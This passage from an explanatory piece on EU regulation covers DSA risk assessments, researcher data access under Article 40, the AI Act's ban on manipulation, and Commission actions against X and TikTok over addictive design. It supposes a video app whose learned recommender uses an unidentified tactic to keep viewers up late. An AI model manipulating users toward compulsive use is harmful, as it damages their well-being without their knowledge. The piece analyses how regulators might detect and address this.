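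Companies assess themselves and have little reason to look for evidence of harm, which weakens the assessments. The assessments also cover only actual or foreseeable risks, so they can easily miss an effect that nobody has thought to look for.

Article 40 partly remedies this by letting approved researchers request data from these platforms to study systemic risks. Researchers could look for effects that the company had ignored, using data from far more users than a university could recruit. However, Article 40 doesn't let them run experiments on the platform. If the company had never randomised a feature, its data might not show what the feature caused. Regulators can also demand an explanation of how a recommender works, but the company can't provide one if it doesn't understand the recommender.

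### Enforcement

National authorities enforce the AI Act's ban, and member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint them. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. A viewer who doesn't know that an app is influencing her is unlikely to complain, but authorities can also investigate on their own initiative. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold for the ban is high and includes some highly subjective elements.

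The Commission has acted against large platforms under the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender. It said that TikTok had not adequately assessed the risk to users' well-being and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night. The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it.

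A regulator could bring a case against the video app similar to the one against TikTok. The Commission could reach its preliminary view without describing TikTok's learned policy because it relied on visible features and on signs of compulsive use that the company could measure. It would be harder to challenge an app that had no autoplay or infinite scroll but whose recommender had learned a tactic nobody had identified. The app's viewing records could still show people staying up later, but the regulator would be less able to say what the company should change.
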